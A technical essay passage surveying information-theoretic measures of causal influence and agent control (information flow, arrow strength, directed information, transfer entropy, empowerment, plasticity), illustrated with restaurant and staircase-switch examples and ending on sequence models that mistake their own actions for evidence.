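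Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data assume that such cancellations are rare coincidences. Kennaway argues that a controller's function is to produce them, so they persist when its settings change. Mutual information can reveal some links that correlation misses, but it also disappears if the measurements are too far apart in time.

In a second simulation, Kennaway let the target vary too, and the correlation between the target and the controlled variable was 0.998. The target represents the controller's preference, so the influence of that preference is easy to see once the target varies. Someone who has only watched the car at one set speed has no data on how the setting affects its speed.

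Ay and Polani designed their measure, information flow, to avoid both kinds of error. It is the average KL score, which has the same form as mutual information but with interventions in place of observations:

$$I(V \to O) = \sum_v p(v)\,K(v)$$

Here $K(v)$ is the KL score against the population average, so the flow is zero in the seasonal kitchen. Unlike mutual information, the flow depends on direction. At the original restaurant, it is 0.173 bits from preference to dish and zero from dish to preference, because serving people soup doesn't change what they wanted when they came in.

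Ay and Polani compare measuring information flow to tracking a river by adding dye. But unlike flows of water, flows of information aren't additive, so injecting a little noise into a system doesn't reveal how much information was flowing before. They therefore calculate the flow from a causal model.

They also define the flow from one variable to another while an intervention holds a third fixed, or "imposes" it. For a flow from $X$ to $Z$ that imposes $Y$, the formula is

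$$I(X \to Z \mid do(Y)) = \sum_y p(y) \sum_x p(x \mid do(y)) \sum_z P(z \mid do(x,y))\,\log_2 \frac{P(z \mid do(x,y))}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid do(y))\,P(z \mid do(x',y))}$$

The corresponding observational quantity is the conditional mutual information $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, the average information $X$ gives about $Z$ to someone who already knows $Y$.

Observed dependence and the effect of intervention can disagree completely. In Ay and Polani's example, $W$ affects $X$ and $Y$, which both affect $Z$. Suppose $Z$ is a staircase light with a switch at each end, $X$ and $Y$. The light is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). If a coin toss $W$ sets both switches to the same position, the light is always off. A variable that never changes can't carry information, so $I(W;Z \mid Y) = 0$. But if someone holds switch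 $Y$ in one position, the coin still moves switch $X$, so the coin alone decides whether the light is on. The information flow from $W$ to $Z$ imposing $Y$ is therefore 1 bit.

If nobody touches the switches, the flow from the coin to the light is zero, because the coin's effects along the two paths cancel. Someone who can act only by setting both switches together has no control over the light, but would gain full control if one switch jammed. Imposing a variable can therefore increase a flow, but it can also reduce one by blocking a path that carries information. If every directed path from one variable to another passes through the imposed variables, the flow must be zero, so a positive flow proves that some directed path avoids them.

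### Two kitchens with the same records

Ay and Polani's most important example uses the diamond again, with a different rule for the last variable. In restaurant terms, $W$ is a regular customer's preference, equally likely to be soup or salad. $X$ is the order, $Y$ is the waiter's note of what the customer likes, and $Z$ is the dish. The order and the note always match the preference. Two kitchens respond to them differently:

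- Kitchen A cooks whatever the order says and ignores the note.
- Kitchen B cooks the order if it agrees with the note, and tosses a coin if they disagree.

The order and the note never disagree, so nobody ever sees the coin. Preference, order, note and dish always match in both kitchens, and the two kitchens' records are statistically identical.

The order has different amounts of influence, however. In kitchen A, the flow from order to dish, with the note imposed, is 1 bit. To find the flow in kitchen B, set the note to soup. An order for soup then always brings soup, while an order for salad brings either dish with equal probability. Half of the orders are for soup, because changing the note doesn't affect what the customer wants. The baseline is therefore 75% soup, and the KL scores are 0.415 bits for a soup order and 0.208 bits for a salad order. The average is

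$$I(X \to Z \mid do(Y)) = \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

If we change the order and leave the note alone, the kitchens differ even more. The dish matches the new order every time in kitchen A but only 75% of the time in kitchen B, so the flow is 1 bit in A and 0.19 bits in B.

Observation alone therefore can't settle how much control a variable has. Any formula that uses only the records must give both kitchens the same score, no matter how many evenings the records cover. Jansma (2025) makes this argument in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* against a recent method that splits mutual information into parts and calls them causal. In the restaurant, ordering something that contradicts the note a few times and seeing what comes would tell the kitchens apart.

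The customer's preference, by contrast, has 1 bit of influence on the dish in both kitchens, because changing it changes the order and the note together. So an agent's preferences can have the same control over outcomes in two systems even when its actions have much more control in one than in the other.

### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues ask how strong a particular arrow in a causal graph is, such as the one from order to dish. They propose five postulates:

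1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows is still consistent with the data.
2. If the whole graph is $X \to Y$, the strength of the arrow is $I(X;Y)$.
3. The strength of $X \to Y$ depends only on how $Y$ responds to its parents and on how often each combination of the parents' values occurs (locality).
4. The strength of $X \to Y$ is at least the conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ given the other parents of $Y$ (the lower bound).
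5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

The reason for locality is that the influence of an order on a dish shouldn't depend on what led the customer to place the order. The lower bound holds because, once we know the other parents of $Y$, only the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ can still connect the two, so the arrow must be at least as strong as the dependence it creates.

Information flow fails some of these tests, as the XOR function shows. Let $Y = X \oplus Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are now the two switches and $Y$ is the light, which is on ($Y = 1$) when the switches differ and off ($Y = 0$) when they agree. If two independent coin tosses set the switches, the light is on half the time whichever way we set $X$, so the average causal effect, the mutual information and the information flow from $X$ are all zero. Yet for either position of $Z$, $X$ determines whether the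 light is on, and $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is 1 bit. The influence vanishes only when we average over $Z$, because flipping $X$ turns the light on as often as it turns it off. This requires $Z$ to be equally likely to be 0 or 1. Jansma calculates that if $Z$ is 1 with probability $p$, flipping $X$ changes the probability that the light is on by $|1-2p|$, which is zero for $p = 0.5$ but 0.8 for $p = 0.9$.

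Imposing $Z$ recovers the missing bit, but the flow then depends on which switch copies the other. If $X$ copies $Z$ with a 10% error rate, $X$ varies little once we fix $Z$, and the flow from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.469 bits. If $Z$ instead copies $X$ with the same error rate, fixing $Z$ leaves $X$ free to vary, and the flow is 1 bit. This difference violates locality, because the light responds to the switches in the same way in both cases and each combination of positions is as common in one case as in the other. When $X$ is the copy, the flow also falls to zero as the error rate does. Janzing and colleagues find this unacceptable, since the wire from $X$ is part of why the light stays off.

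Their alternative is to cut the wire. The loose end still needs some input, so they feed it random values of $X$ that occur as often as before but are independent of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence of the original joint distribution from the distribution after the cut:

$$C_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(y \mid x',z)}$$

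In every version of the XOR example above, the real $X$ and $Z$ determine the light, and after the cut the light is random. The strength is therefore always 1 bit.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random. The arrow's strength measures how much this would change people's chances of infection, given their age and whether they had wanted the vaccine.

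The arrow from order to dish has a strength of 1 bit in kitchen A and 0.415 bits in kitchen B, where the information flow was 0.31 bits. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explain that such differences arise because the two measures average the same KL scores with different weights. Information flow treats the order and the note as independent, so it also counts cases in which they contradict each other. Arrow strength counts only the combinations that occur, and in those the order always agrees with the note and scores 0.415 bits.

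Arrow strengths do not simply add up. If a diner tells five waiters the same order and the kitchen follows the majority, cutting one or two of the waiter-to-kitchen arrows changes nothing, so each arrow has zero strength, but all five together have a strength of 1 bit. Total arrow strength can also exceed information flow. If someone tosses a coin and tells ten people the result, and each writes it down, the arrows have a total strength of 10 bits, but the information flow to the ten notes together is only 1 bit because there are only two possible messages.

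We also cannot work out the total effect from the strengths of arrows when paths work against each other. Schamberg and colleagues use the standard example of a birth control pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill makes no difference to the risk. The arrows involved still have positive strength, and by the fifth postulate so does any set that contains them.

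Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure depends on its purpose and that other measures may reasonably violate their postulates. Cutting wires is the right method for an engineer who wants to know which wire matters. For an agent's control over an outcome, I think information flow is better, because it counts everything that a change of preference would bring about. It is zero for the staircase light, which is also right for a person who can't see the other switch, just as two buttons give no control to someone who doesn't know which one turns the lamp on.

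### When records are enough

Experiments on people's preferences are hard to arrange, so it matters when we can calculate the effects of intervention from ordinary records. The easiest case is the absence of confounding, which a randomised trial guarantees. Without it, we may be able to adjust for the confounder. For a diner whose taste depends on the season, the adjustment formula is

$$P(o \mid do(v)) = \sum_s P(o \mid v,s)\,P(s)$$

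For each season, we find how often diners with preference $v$ got outcome $o$, then average these frequencies, weighting each season by how common it is overall. The observed probability $P(o \mid v)$ instead weights each season by how common it is among diners with that preference.

Pearl's back-door criterion describes which variables are suitable for $S$, given a causal graph. They must block every path between preference and outcome that begins with an arrow into the preference, and the preference must not affect any of them. Adjusting for the order, for example, would remove the influence we want to measure. *Directed Information* presents Maxim Raginsky's version of the criterion, in which the first condition becomes a requirement that the KL divergence between observing and intervening be zero once we know $S$.

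Suppose the seasonal kitchen now partly responds to diners' preferences. If the preferred dish is in season, the kitchen serves it. If not, it chooses between the two dishes by coin toss. (This is kitchen B's rule, with the preference in place of the order and the season in place of the note.) If preferences match the season 90% of the time, soup-lovers get soup with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the mutual information is 0.714 bits. Adjusting for the season gives a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a flow of only 0.189 bits. The table shows, in bits, how the results change as preferences follow the season more or less closely.

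| Preferences that match the season | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information, given the season | Information flow | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| 90% | 0.714 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.394 |
| 99% | 0.955 | 0.035 | 0.189 | 0.413 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.415 |

The kitchen's rule and the information flow are the same in every row. In the first row, tastes don't depend on the season, so there is no confounding and mutual information equals the flow. As tastes match the season more closely, mutual information increasingly overstates the effect of preference by including the effect of the season. Conditional mutual information increasingly understates the effect of preference, because preferences vary less within each season.

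This matters because *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* (Wieczorek and Roth, 2019) recommends finding a set of confounders and then quantifying the effect by the conditional mutual information given that set. This procedure removes the dependence due to the season, but it can also make a real influence look negligible. Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information never exceeds the arrow strength, and that the two are equal when the parents are independent, as in the first row.

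The last row shows that the records must also contain the combinations of values that the formula needs. If tastes always match the season, the records include no soup-lovers in summer, so they can't supply $P(\text{soup} \mid \text{prefers soup, summer})$. The same records would fit a kitchen that chooses only by season, with a flow of zero, or one that chooses only by the diner's preference, with a flow of 1 bit. I could fill in 0.189 only because I had specified the kitchen's rule. If tastes matched the season 99% of the time, about ten of 1,000 evenings would be informative, too few for a reliable estimate.

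### Other causal versions of mutual information

Mutual information is both an average KL divergence and a reduction in entropy. Ay and Polani made the first form causal. Simoes and colleagues did the same for the second, and their measure depends on an "intervention protocol", a probability $p'(v)$ for each value that the experimenter might set. The causal entropy is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains on average after the intervention, and the causal information gain is the amount by which it is lower than the original uncertainty:

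$$H_c = \sum_v p'(v)\,H(O \mid do(v)), \qquad I_c = H(O) - H_c$$

For the ice-cream shop, this gives 0.41 bits for advertising and zero for shorts, as it should.

If the protocol sets each preference as often as it naturally occurs, information flow, like causal information gain, is an entropy of the outcomes minus $H_c$. Causal information gain uses the entropy of the observed outcomes, while information flow uses the entropy of the outcomes when the protocol assigns the preferences at random. Without confounding, the two measures are equal.

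Causal information gain can be negative when there is confounding, as Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) point out in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*. The staircase light is an extreme case. While the same coin sets both switches, the light is always off and its entropy is zero. If we set one switch ourselves and the coin still sets the other, the light is on half the time and its entropy is 1 bit. The causal information gain of the switch we set is therefore −1 bit, and its information flow is zero.

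Simoes and colleagues also found that the gain can increase along a causal chain. Suppose that half of all diners order soup and get tomato or onion at random, while the other half order salad and get salad. The entropy of the dish is 1.5 bits, and the protocol "always order soup" reduces it to 1 bit, a gain of 0.5 bits. Both soups are hot and the salad is cold, so the same protocol reduces the entropy of whether the dish is hot from 1 bit to zero, a gain of 1 bit. Information flow can't increase along a simple chain like this one. Under this protocol it would be zero for both variables, because the order never varies.

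Causal information gain therefore describes how predictable an intervention makes the outcome, while information flow describes how much the outcome depends on which intervention we choose. Predictability matters to an agent, but it isn't enough to show influence. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, a cause raises the probability of an effect from an overall average of 0.2 to 0.8. The entropy is the same at both probabilities, so the gain from this intervention is zero, although its KL score is 1.2 bits.

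With a protocol, the analyst can also ignore how often each input naturally occurs. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses "effective information", the mutual information when an intervention makes all inputs equally likely. It depends only on the mechanism, so unlike information flow, it stays the same in a town where most diners prefer soup.

Schamberg and colleagues keep the KL form but calculate it for one value of the cause at a time. Their "specific total effect" is the KL score. They then separate the direct effect of a cause from its effect through an intermediate variable. The waiter who knows a regular customer's tastes is a case where both matter. Suppose that diners order the dish they prefer 90% of the time, and that the waiter spots half of the mistakes and corrects them. The kitchen makes no mistakes of its own, and preferences are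 evenly split. A soup-lover then gets soup with probability 0.95. To find how much of this comes from each path, we replace the preference on one path with that of a random diner and leave the other path alone:

| What a random diner's preference replaces | Probability of soup | KL score against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both the order and the waiter's knowledge (total effect) | 0.50 | 0.714 |
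| Only the waiter's knowledge (natural direct effect) | 0.70 | 0.289 |
| Only the order (natural indirect effect) | 0.75 | 0.208 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.497 bits, less than the total. In other cases they can add up to more than the total, as with the birth control pill, where both effects are positive and the total can be zero. Schamberg and colleagues accept this mismatch in exchange for a measure that is never negative. They applied their measures to the climate of the North American Pacific Northwest and found that the warm and cold phases of the El Niño cycle affect land temperatures there unequally, a difference that averaging over both phases would have hidden.

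Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, raised two objections to his earlier work with Polani. An intervention disturbs the system, so the result may not describe the undisturbed system. Information flow also lacks a chain rule, which would let the contributions of several inputs add up to the total. His revised measure uses no interventions. It treats two values of an input as the same if the mechanism responds to them identically whatever the other inputs are, and it calculates information only from the distinctions that remain.

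In the original seasonal kitchen, preference and season together give 1 bit of information about the dish. The ordinary chain rule attributes 0.531 bits to the preference and the remaining 0.469 to the season. But the kitchen responds identically to soup-lovers and salad-lovers, so Ay's method merges them and correctly attributes zero bits to the preference and the full 1 bit to the season.

The method still requires knowledge of the mechanism, including its response to combinations that may never occur, and so far it covers only several inputs with a single output. A more serious flaw for measuring control, as Ay demonstrates, is that a tiny change in the mechanism can change the result completely. Suppose the seasonal kitchen follows the diner's preference on one evening in a thousand. It now treats soup-lovers and salad-lovers slightly differently, so the method no longer merges them.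 The preference's contribution jumps from zero to 0.531 bits, which is all of the confounded mutual information, while the interventional flow rises to less than a millionth of a bit.

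## Feedback over time and directed information

In most of the examples so far, the agent made its choice and the outcome followed. When an agent acts repeatedly, its later actions also depend on earlier outcomes. Mutual information includes this dependence, so it overstates the agent's control.

Suppose a diner eats at the same restaurant on two evenings. The kitchen ignores orders and tosses a coin each evening to choose between soup and salad. The diner orders at random on the first evening, and on the second evening orders the dish that was served on the first. The second order is always the same as the first dish, so the mutual information between the two orders and the two dishes is 1 bit, although no order has affected any dish.

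In 1990 the information theorist James Massey defined a measure for such cases, directed information, which builds on Hans Marko's theory of two-way communication. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be an agent's actions and $O_1, \dots, O_n$ its observations, with each action coming just before the observation of the same number. Then

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

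where $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation to someone who already knows the earlier observations. Mutual information is almost the same sum, except that every term includes all $n$ actions, even those the agent has yet to take.

For the diner, the first term, $I(A_1; O_1)$, is zero because the kitchen ignored a random order. The second, $I(A_{1:2}; O_2 \mid O_1)$, is zero because a new coin toss decides the second dish. So the directed information from orders to dishes is zero. The misleading bit in the mutual information comes from its first term, $I(A_{1:2}; O_1)$, which includes the information the second order carries about the earlier dish.

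That bit measures a real influence in the other direction, from the first dish to the second order. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, restate a conservation law that Massey later proved with Peter Massey:

$$I(A_{1:n}; O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

The last sum is the directed information from observations to later actions. Neither part can be negative, so the directed information from actions to observations never exceeds the mutual information. The two are equal when the actions don't respond to the observations.

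### Two processes that copy each other

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber proposed in 2000, applies a similar idea to any two processes $X$ and $Y$ that unfold together. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is

$$I(Y_{1:k};\, X_{k+1} \mid X_{1:k})$$

or how much the past of $Y$ improves predictions of the next value of $X$ for someone who already knows the past of $X$.

Ay and Polani found a simple case where transfer entropy fails to detect influence. Suppose two friends eat together every week, and each orders what the other had the week before. In the first week, a coin toss decides who has soup and who has salad, and after that each friend alternates between the two. Each friend's own record is enough to predict their next order, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Yet each friend's order completely determines the other's next one. If we set one friend's latest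 order ourselves, the information flow from the other's latest order to that friend's next order is 1 bit.

The same records would result if each friend ignored the other and never had the same dish two weeks in a row. Transfer entropy would still be zero, this time correctly, and so would the information flow. As with the two kitchens that had identical records, no formula based on the records alone can distinguish the two cases.

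Janzing and colleagues point out that transfer entropy still gives wrong results when the copying is noisy, so the problem isn't limited to perfectly regular examples. The table compares transfer entropy with their measure, arrow strength, for friends who sometimes copy wrongly.

| Copying errors | Transfer entropy (bits) | Arrow strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.919 |
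| 10% | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When errors increase from 0% to 10%, the friends influence each other less, but transfer entropy rises. As in Schamberg and Coleman's example of two sequences that copy each other, most of the transfer entropy comes from errors, which the receiver's own past can't predict.

Directed information also conditions on the receiver's whole past, and Janzing and colleagues note that it has the same problem. Suppose the kitchen now delivers the dish ordered 80% of the time, and the diner still orders on the second evening whatever dish arrived on the first. The directed information from orders to dishes is 0.278 bits, all of it from the first evening. The second order affects the second dish just as much as the first order affects the first dish, but anyone who knows the first dish already knows the second order, so the second evening's term is zero. If the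 diner ordered at random on both evenings, the total would be 0.556 bits, although the kitchen would treat orders exactly as before.

If a fixed rule without randomness determines each action from earlier observations, the directed information from actions to observations is zero, however much the actions affect the observations. A cruise control with a fixed target speed therefore scores zero. Hidden common causes can also make directed information too high. With only one step, directed information equals mutual information, so in the seasonal kitchen it would also indicate an influence that the orders don't have.

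### Closed-loop empowerment

An agent that follows a fixed rule may still be able to do many other things. To measure that ability, we can look for the way of behaving that produces the most directed information. Capdepuy (2010) used directed information to bring feedback into the study of empowerment in a doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. The resulting closed-loop empowerment is

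$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{closed}} = \max_{\pi} I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n})$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, a rule (possibly with random choices) for selecting each action in light of everything that has happened so far. Researchers call the original definition open-loop, because the agent fixes its actions in advance.

Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Closed-loop empowerment is a maximum over a set of policies that includes fixed action sequences, for which directed information equals mutual information. It also counts the whole course of events, including the final state.

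In a simple example, a gust of wind blows a person on a narrow bridge to the left or right edge with equal probability. The person then takes one step sideways. A step inward leads back to the middle, where the person can leave a lamp on or off, and a step outward leads into the river, where the person can do nothing more.

| What counts as the outcome | Walker plans both actions in advance | Walker responds to the gust |
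|---|---|---|
| Final result (river, lamp on or lamp off) | 0.5 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Whole course of events, including the gust | 1.5 bits | 1.585 bits |

A walker who plans in advance falls half the time whichever step they choose, and so controls the lamp only half the time. A walker who feels the gust first can reliably bring about any of the three final results, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. The planner's score of 1.5 bits for the whole course of events is misleadingly high. Someone who saw the gust and the fall could work out which way the planner had stepped, but the planner could not choose whether to fall.

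Comparing all policies directly is impractical for longer problems. Stas Tiomkin and Naftali Tishby proposed a step-by-step method in 2017, and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) builds on this method and others. A Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the gain from the next step plus the value of the next state, so we can work backwards from the end. On the bridge, the middle has a value of 1 bit because of the lamp, and the river has a value of 0. A walker at the edge who steps inward with probability $p$ gains the entropy of that choice, plus 1 bit with probability $p$. The total is largest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 0.918 + 0.667 = 1.585 bits.

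Open-loop estimates can also send an agent to the wrong place. In a grid world from *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), an agent at the centre that can't react to its position is more likely to trigger a reset the longer its action sequence is. Open-loop empowerment is therefore highest in a corridor in one corner, and an agent that maximises it goes there. With policies that respond to the current state, empowerment at the centre grows with the number of steps, and the agent prefers to stay there.

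Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define process empowerment, another closed-loop measure, which takes the choice of a whole policy as the input instead of an action sequence. They caution that the problem doesn't simply reduce to the feedback capacity of traditional information theory. In a deterministic world, where the agent's actions settle everything that follows, process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment. They compared the two in their own windy bridge scenario, in a hallway with obstacles and random disturbances, and in a race against an opponent that occasionally interferes. Process empowerment coped better with noise where one mistake could be irreversible. They chose these scenarios to bring out the difference, and open-loop empowerment has worked well in many calmer ones.

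### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues also study influence in the other direction, from observations to actions, which they call plasticity. In machine learning, the word usually refers to a neural network's ability to keep learning. Here it concerns only behaviour, so an agent has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing or if its actions depend only on its own earlier actions.

Massey's formula requires two sequences that both start at the beginning and have the same length. To ask how much last week's observations affected this week's actions, Abel and colleagues define a generalised directed information between any two time windows:

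$$I(X_{a:b} \to Y_{c:d}) = \sum_{t} I(X_{a:\min(b,t)};\, Y_t \mid Y_{<t},\, X_{<a})$$

Here $t$ covers the steps of the second window, except any before the first window begins, and $Y_{<t}$ is the values of $Y$ before step $t$. Each term also conditions on $X_{<a}$, the values of $X$ before its window. This prevents an early recorded event that affected both windows from counting as influence of one on the other, but it can't correct for causes missing from the record.

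The plasticity of an agent $\lambda$ is the largest directed information from observations to actions in any environment $e$ from a chosen set:

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda) = \max_{e} I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

If the set contains only one environment, there is nothing to maximise, and the formula measures how much the agent actually responds to that environment. Empowerment also has a version for one particular agent.

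In this framework, agents and environments are the same kind of object, because each receives a history and produces the next symbol, possibly at random. An agent's plasticity is therefore the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In two-player poker, for example, each player is the other's environment. When one player has more chips and so more possible bets, the other has more to respond to.

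The conservation law then implies a limit. For one agent in one environment, empowerment and plasticity over the same windows add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, given what came before. This can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. With windows of $n$ steps,

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le n \min(\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The published formula has $n-1$ in place of $n$, apparently a slip, since it would rule out any influence in a single step.) In suitable cases an agent can reach the limit with empowerment alone or with plasticity alone, and the other is then zero.

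Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light. The lever works more often in each room to the right, and always works in the last. The mouse gets the most new information to respond to in the leftmost room and has the most influence in the rightmost.

The limit applies only when both measures cover the same time windows, so an agent can alternate between periods of learning and periods of control. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's report on a talk from March 2026, adds that an agent well below the limit can increase either quantity without reducing the other. Abel also described experiments with simple learning agents that repeatedly chose between two gambles. Plasticity fell as the agents acted more randomly, and reached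 zero when they ignored their experience altogether. Empowerment was higher in agents that began with optimistic expectations, because they tried both gambles instead of sticking to one.

Lucas and Precup tested what happens when an agent maximises plasticity. Their smallest environment has two states, and in one of them the agent fully controls which state comes next. The best policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. In a larger environment, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action led to a random place. It chose the random room because it would have the most unpredictable observations to respond to there.

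The zero doesn't mean that the first agent lost its ability to affect anything. It acted by a fixed rule, so its actions gave no information beyond what the observations already contained, just like the diner's second order. A driver who responds to every bend by a fixed rule would also have high plasticity and zero empowerment, but would still be in control of the car. The trade-off therefore limits how much independent variation an agent's actions contribute, and doesn't show that responsive agents must be weak. If the driver's destination varies, the actions no longer follow from the observations alone, and the influence becomes measurable. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar step in a chain of bounds on how much behaviour reveals about a person's goal.)

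Plasticity is also counterintuitively zero in any deterministic environment, because the agent's actions determine every observation, so the observations contain no independent information. Abel and colleagues accept this because such an environment couldn't have turned out otherwise. They suggest that measuring influence on the agent's memory or beliefs might avoid the problem, since a world can look random to an agent that forgets part of its past. They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. But if we measure plasticity in a single deterministic environment, nothing in that environment would count as an agent.

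### Prediction without control, and control without knowledge

An agent can control something without understanding it. Csaky (2026) examines this in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft about agents that observe and act through "bridges", such as cameras, tools and access permissions. Part of each bridge belongs to the agent and part belongs to the world. For example, an agent can choose where a camera points, but something in the room may block the view.

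Csaky proves that prediction and empowerment can come apart by any amount. Imagine a hidden message on a whiteboard:

- Someone who reads it through a window knows all of it but can't change it.
- Someone outside the room who controls a panel of lamps has plenty of empowerment but learns nothing about the message.
- Someone who wipes the board can predict exactly what it will show, again without learning the message.

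The agent needs enough memory to hold the message if it reads the board, or enough control over the board if it wipes it. Either method could produce a perfect prediction, so a perfect prediction isn't evidence that the agent has learned anything.

These separations make it risky to maximise one quantity as a stand-in for another. Csaky shows that the possible loss depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies across all the options. Suppose one option scores 0.8 for both empowerment and knowledge, while another scores 0.7 for empowerment and 1 for knowledge. An agent that maximises empowerment picks the first option and gets 0.2 less knowledge than the second would give, even though the first option's two scores are equal.

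In one of Csaky's benchmarks, an agent has to identify a hidden 4-bit variable but can also adjust an irrelevant 8-bit setting. An agent that maximises empowerment adjusts the setting, learns nothing about the variable, and guesses it correctly one time in 16. In another benchmark, an agent that minimised prediction error did equally badly because it overwrote what it was supposed to inspect. Csaky's algorithm, which rewards an agent for closing the gaps in task-relevant information and control, succeeded every time. Csaky gave the algorithm an exact model of the task and designed the benchmarks to expose these failures, so the results show that the failures are possible, but not that they are common.

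Csaky also derives a version of the limit on empowerment and plasticity. If all dependence between actions and observations passes through a record of at most $b$ bits, the directed information from actions to observations and the directed information from observations to actions add up to at most $b$ bits. When $b$ is small, an agent may therefore have to trade off influencing the world against responding to it, even if it has many possible actions and observations.

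### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Directed information treats actions and observations differently, but many systems that learn from records don't. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item from the items before it, and people often turn such a model into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that this can produce false inferences, because the model treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

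Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The records come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that learns from these records correctly predicts a prize whenever the expert opens a box. Now let the model choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as an observation, it infers that the prize is in box 1, because the expert would only have opened box 1 if the prize had been there:

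$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1$$

It would have been just as certain about box 2. The location of the prize is a confounder, which affected both the expert's choices and the results in the records but had no effect on the model's choice. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the two locations equally likely:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

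The error also distorts measures of control. In the expert's records, the choice of box carries 1 bit of information about the prize's location, but the information flow from choice to location is zero.

The model's mistake can persist even after it sees results. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the model's action and $o$ the result. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

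$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The correct version uses $do(a)$ and omits the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have taken the action. The model can learn from the effects of its action, but not from having taken it.

Ortega and colleagues tested both versions on a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall to about 8%. If the model counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 33% instead, because the model treats the pull as an expert's choice, and that outweighs the loss.

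In three runs of 20 pulls with the wrong update, the model mostly repeated its early choices and twice settled on a bad arm. In three runs with the correct update, it explored more and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the model gets stuck, but the calculation explains why it gets stuck.

For a language model, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. If a person says that tacos are on the menu, that is evidence about the menu, because the person may have read it. The model's own earlier statement isn't evidence of this kind, but a model that treats all text alike will treat it as if an informed person had written it. If developers add the model's output to its training data, further training can reinforce the resulting false beliefs.

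The error is small when the observations already reveal the hidden facts, such as when the user has pasted in the whole menu. For other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training. The model chooses an action, an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done, and training adjusts the model toward the expert's choice. The model's own action stays in the history but no longer counts as evidence about the hidden facts. This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings of experts generally aren't enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model departs from them.

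## What it means to intervene on a preference

Most of the scores in the restaurant examples depend on setting a preference from outside. This is harder to picture than setting an action, which someone can do by opening the box or placing the order themselves. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that interventions on psychological variables are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning they change several things at once, and "soft", meaning they shift a variable without fixing its value.

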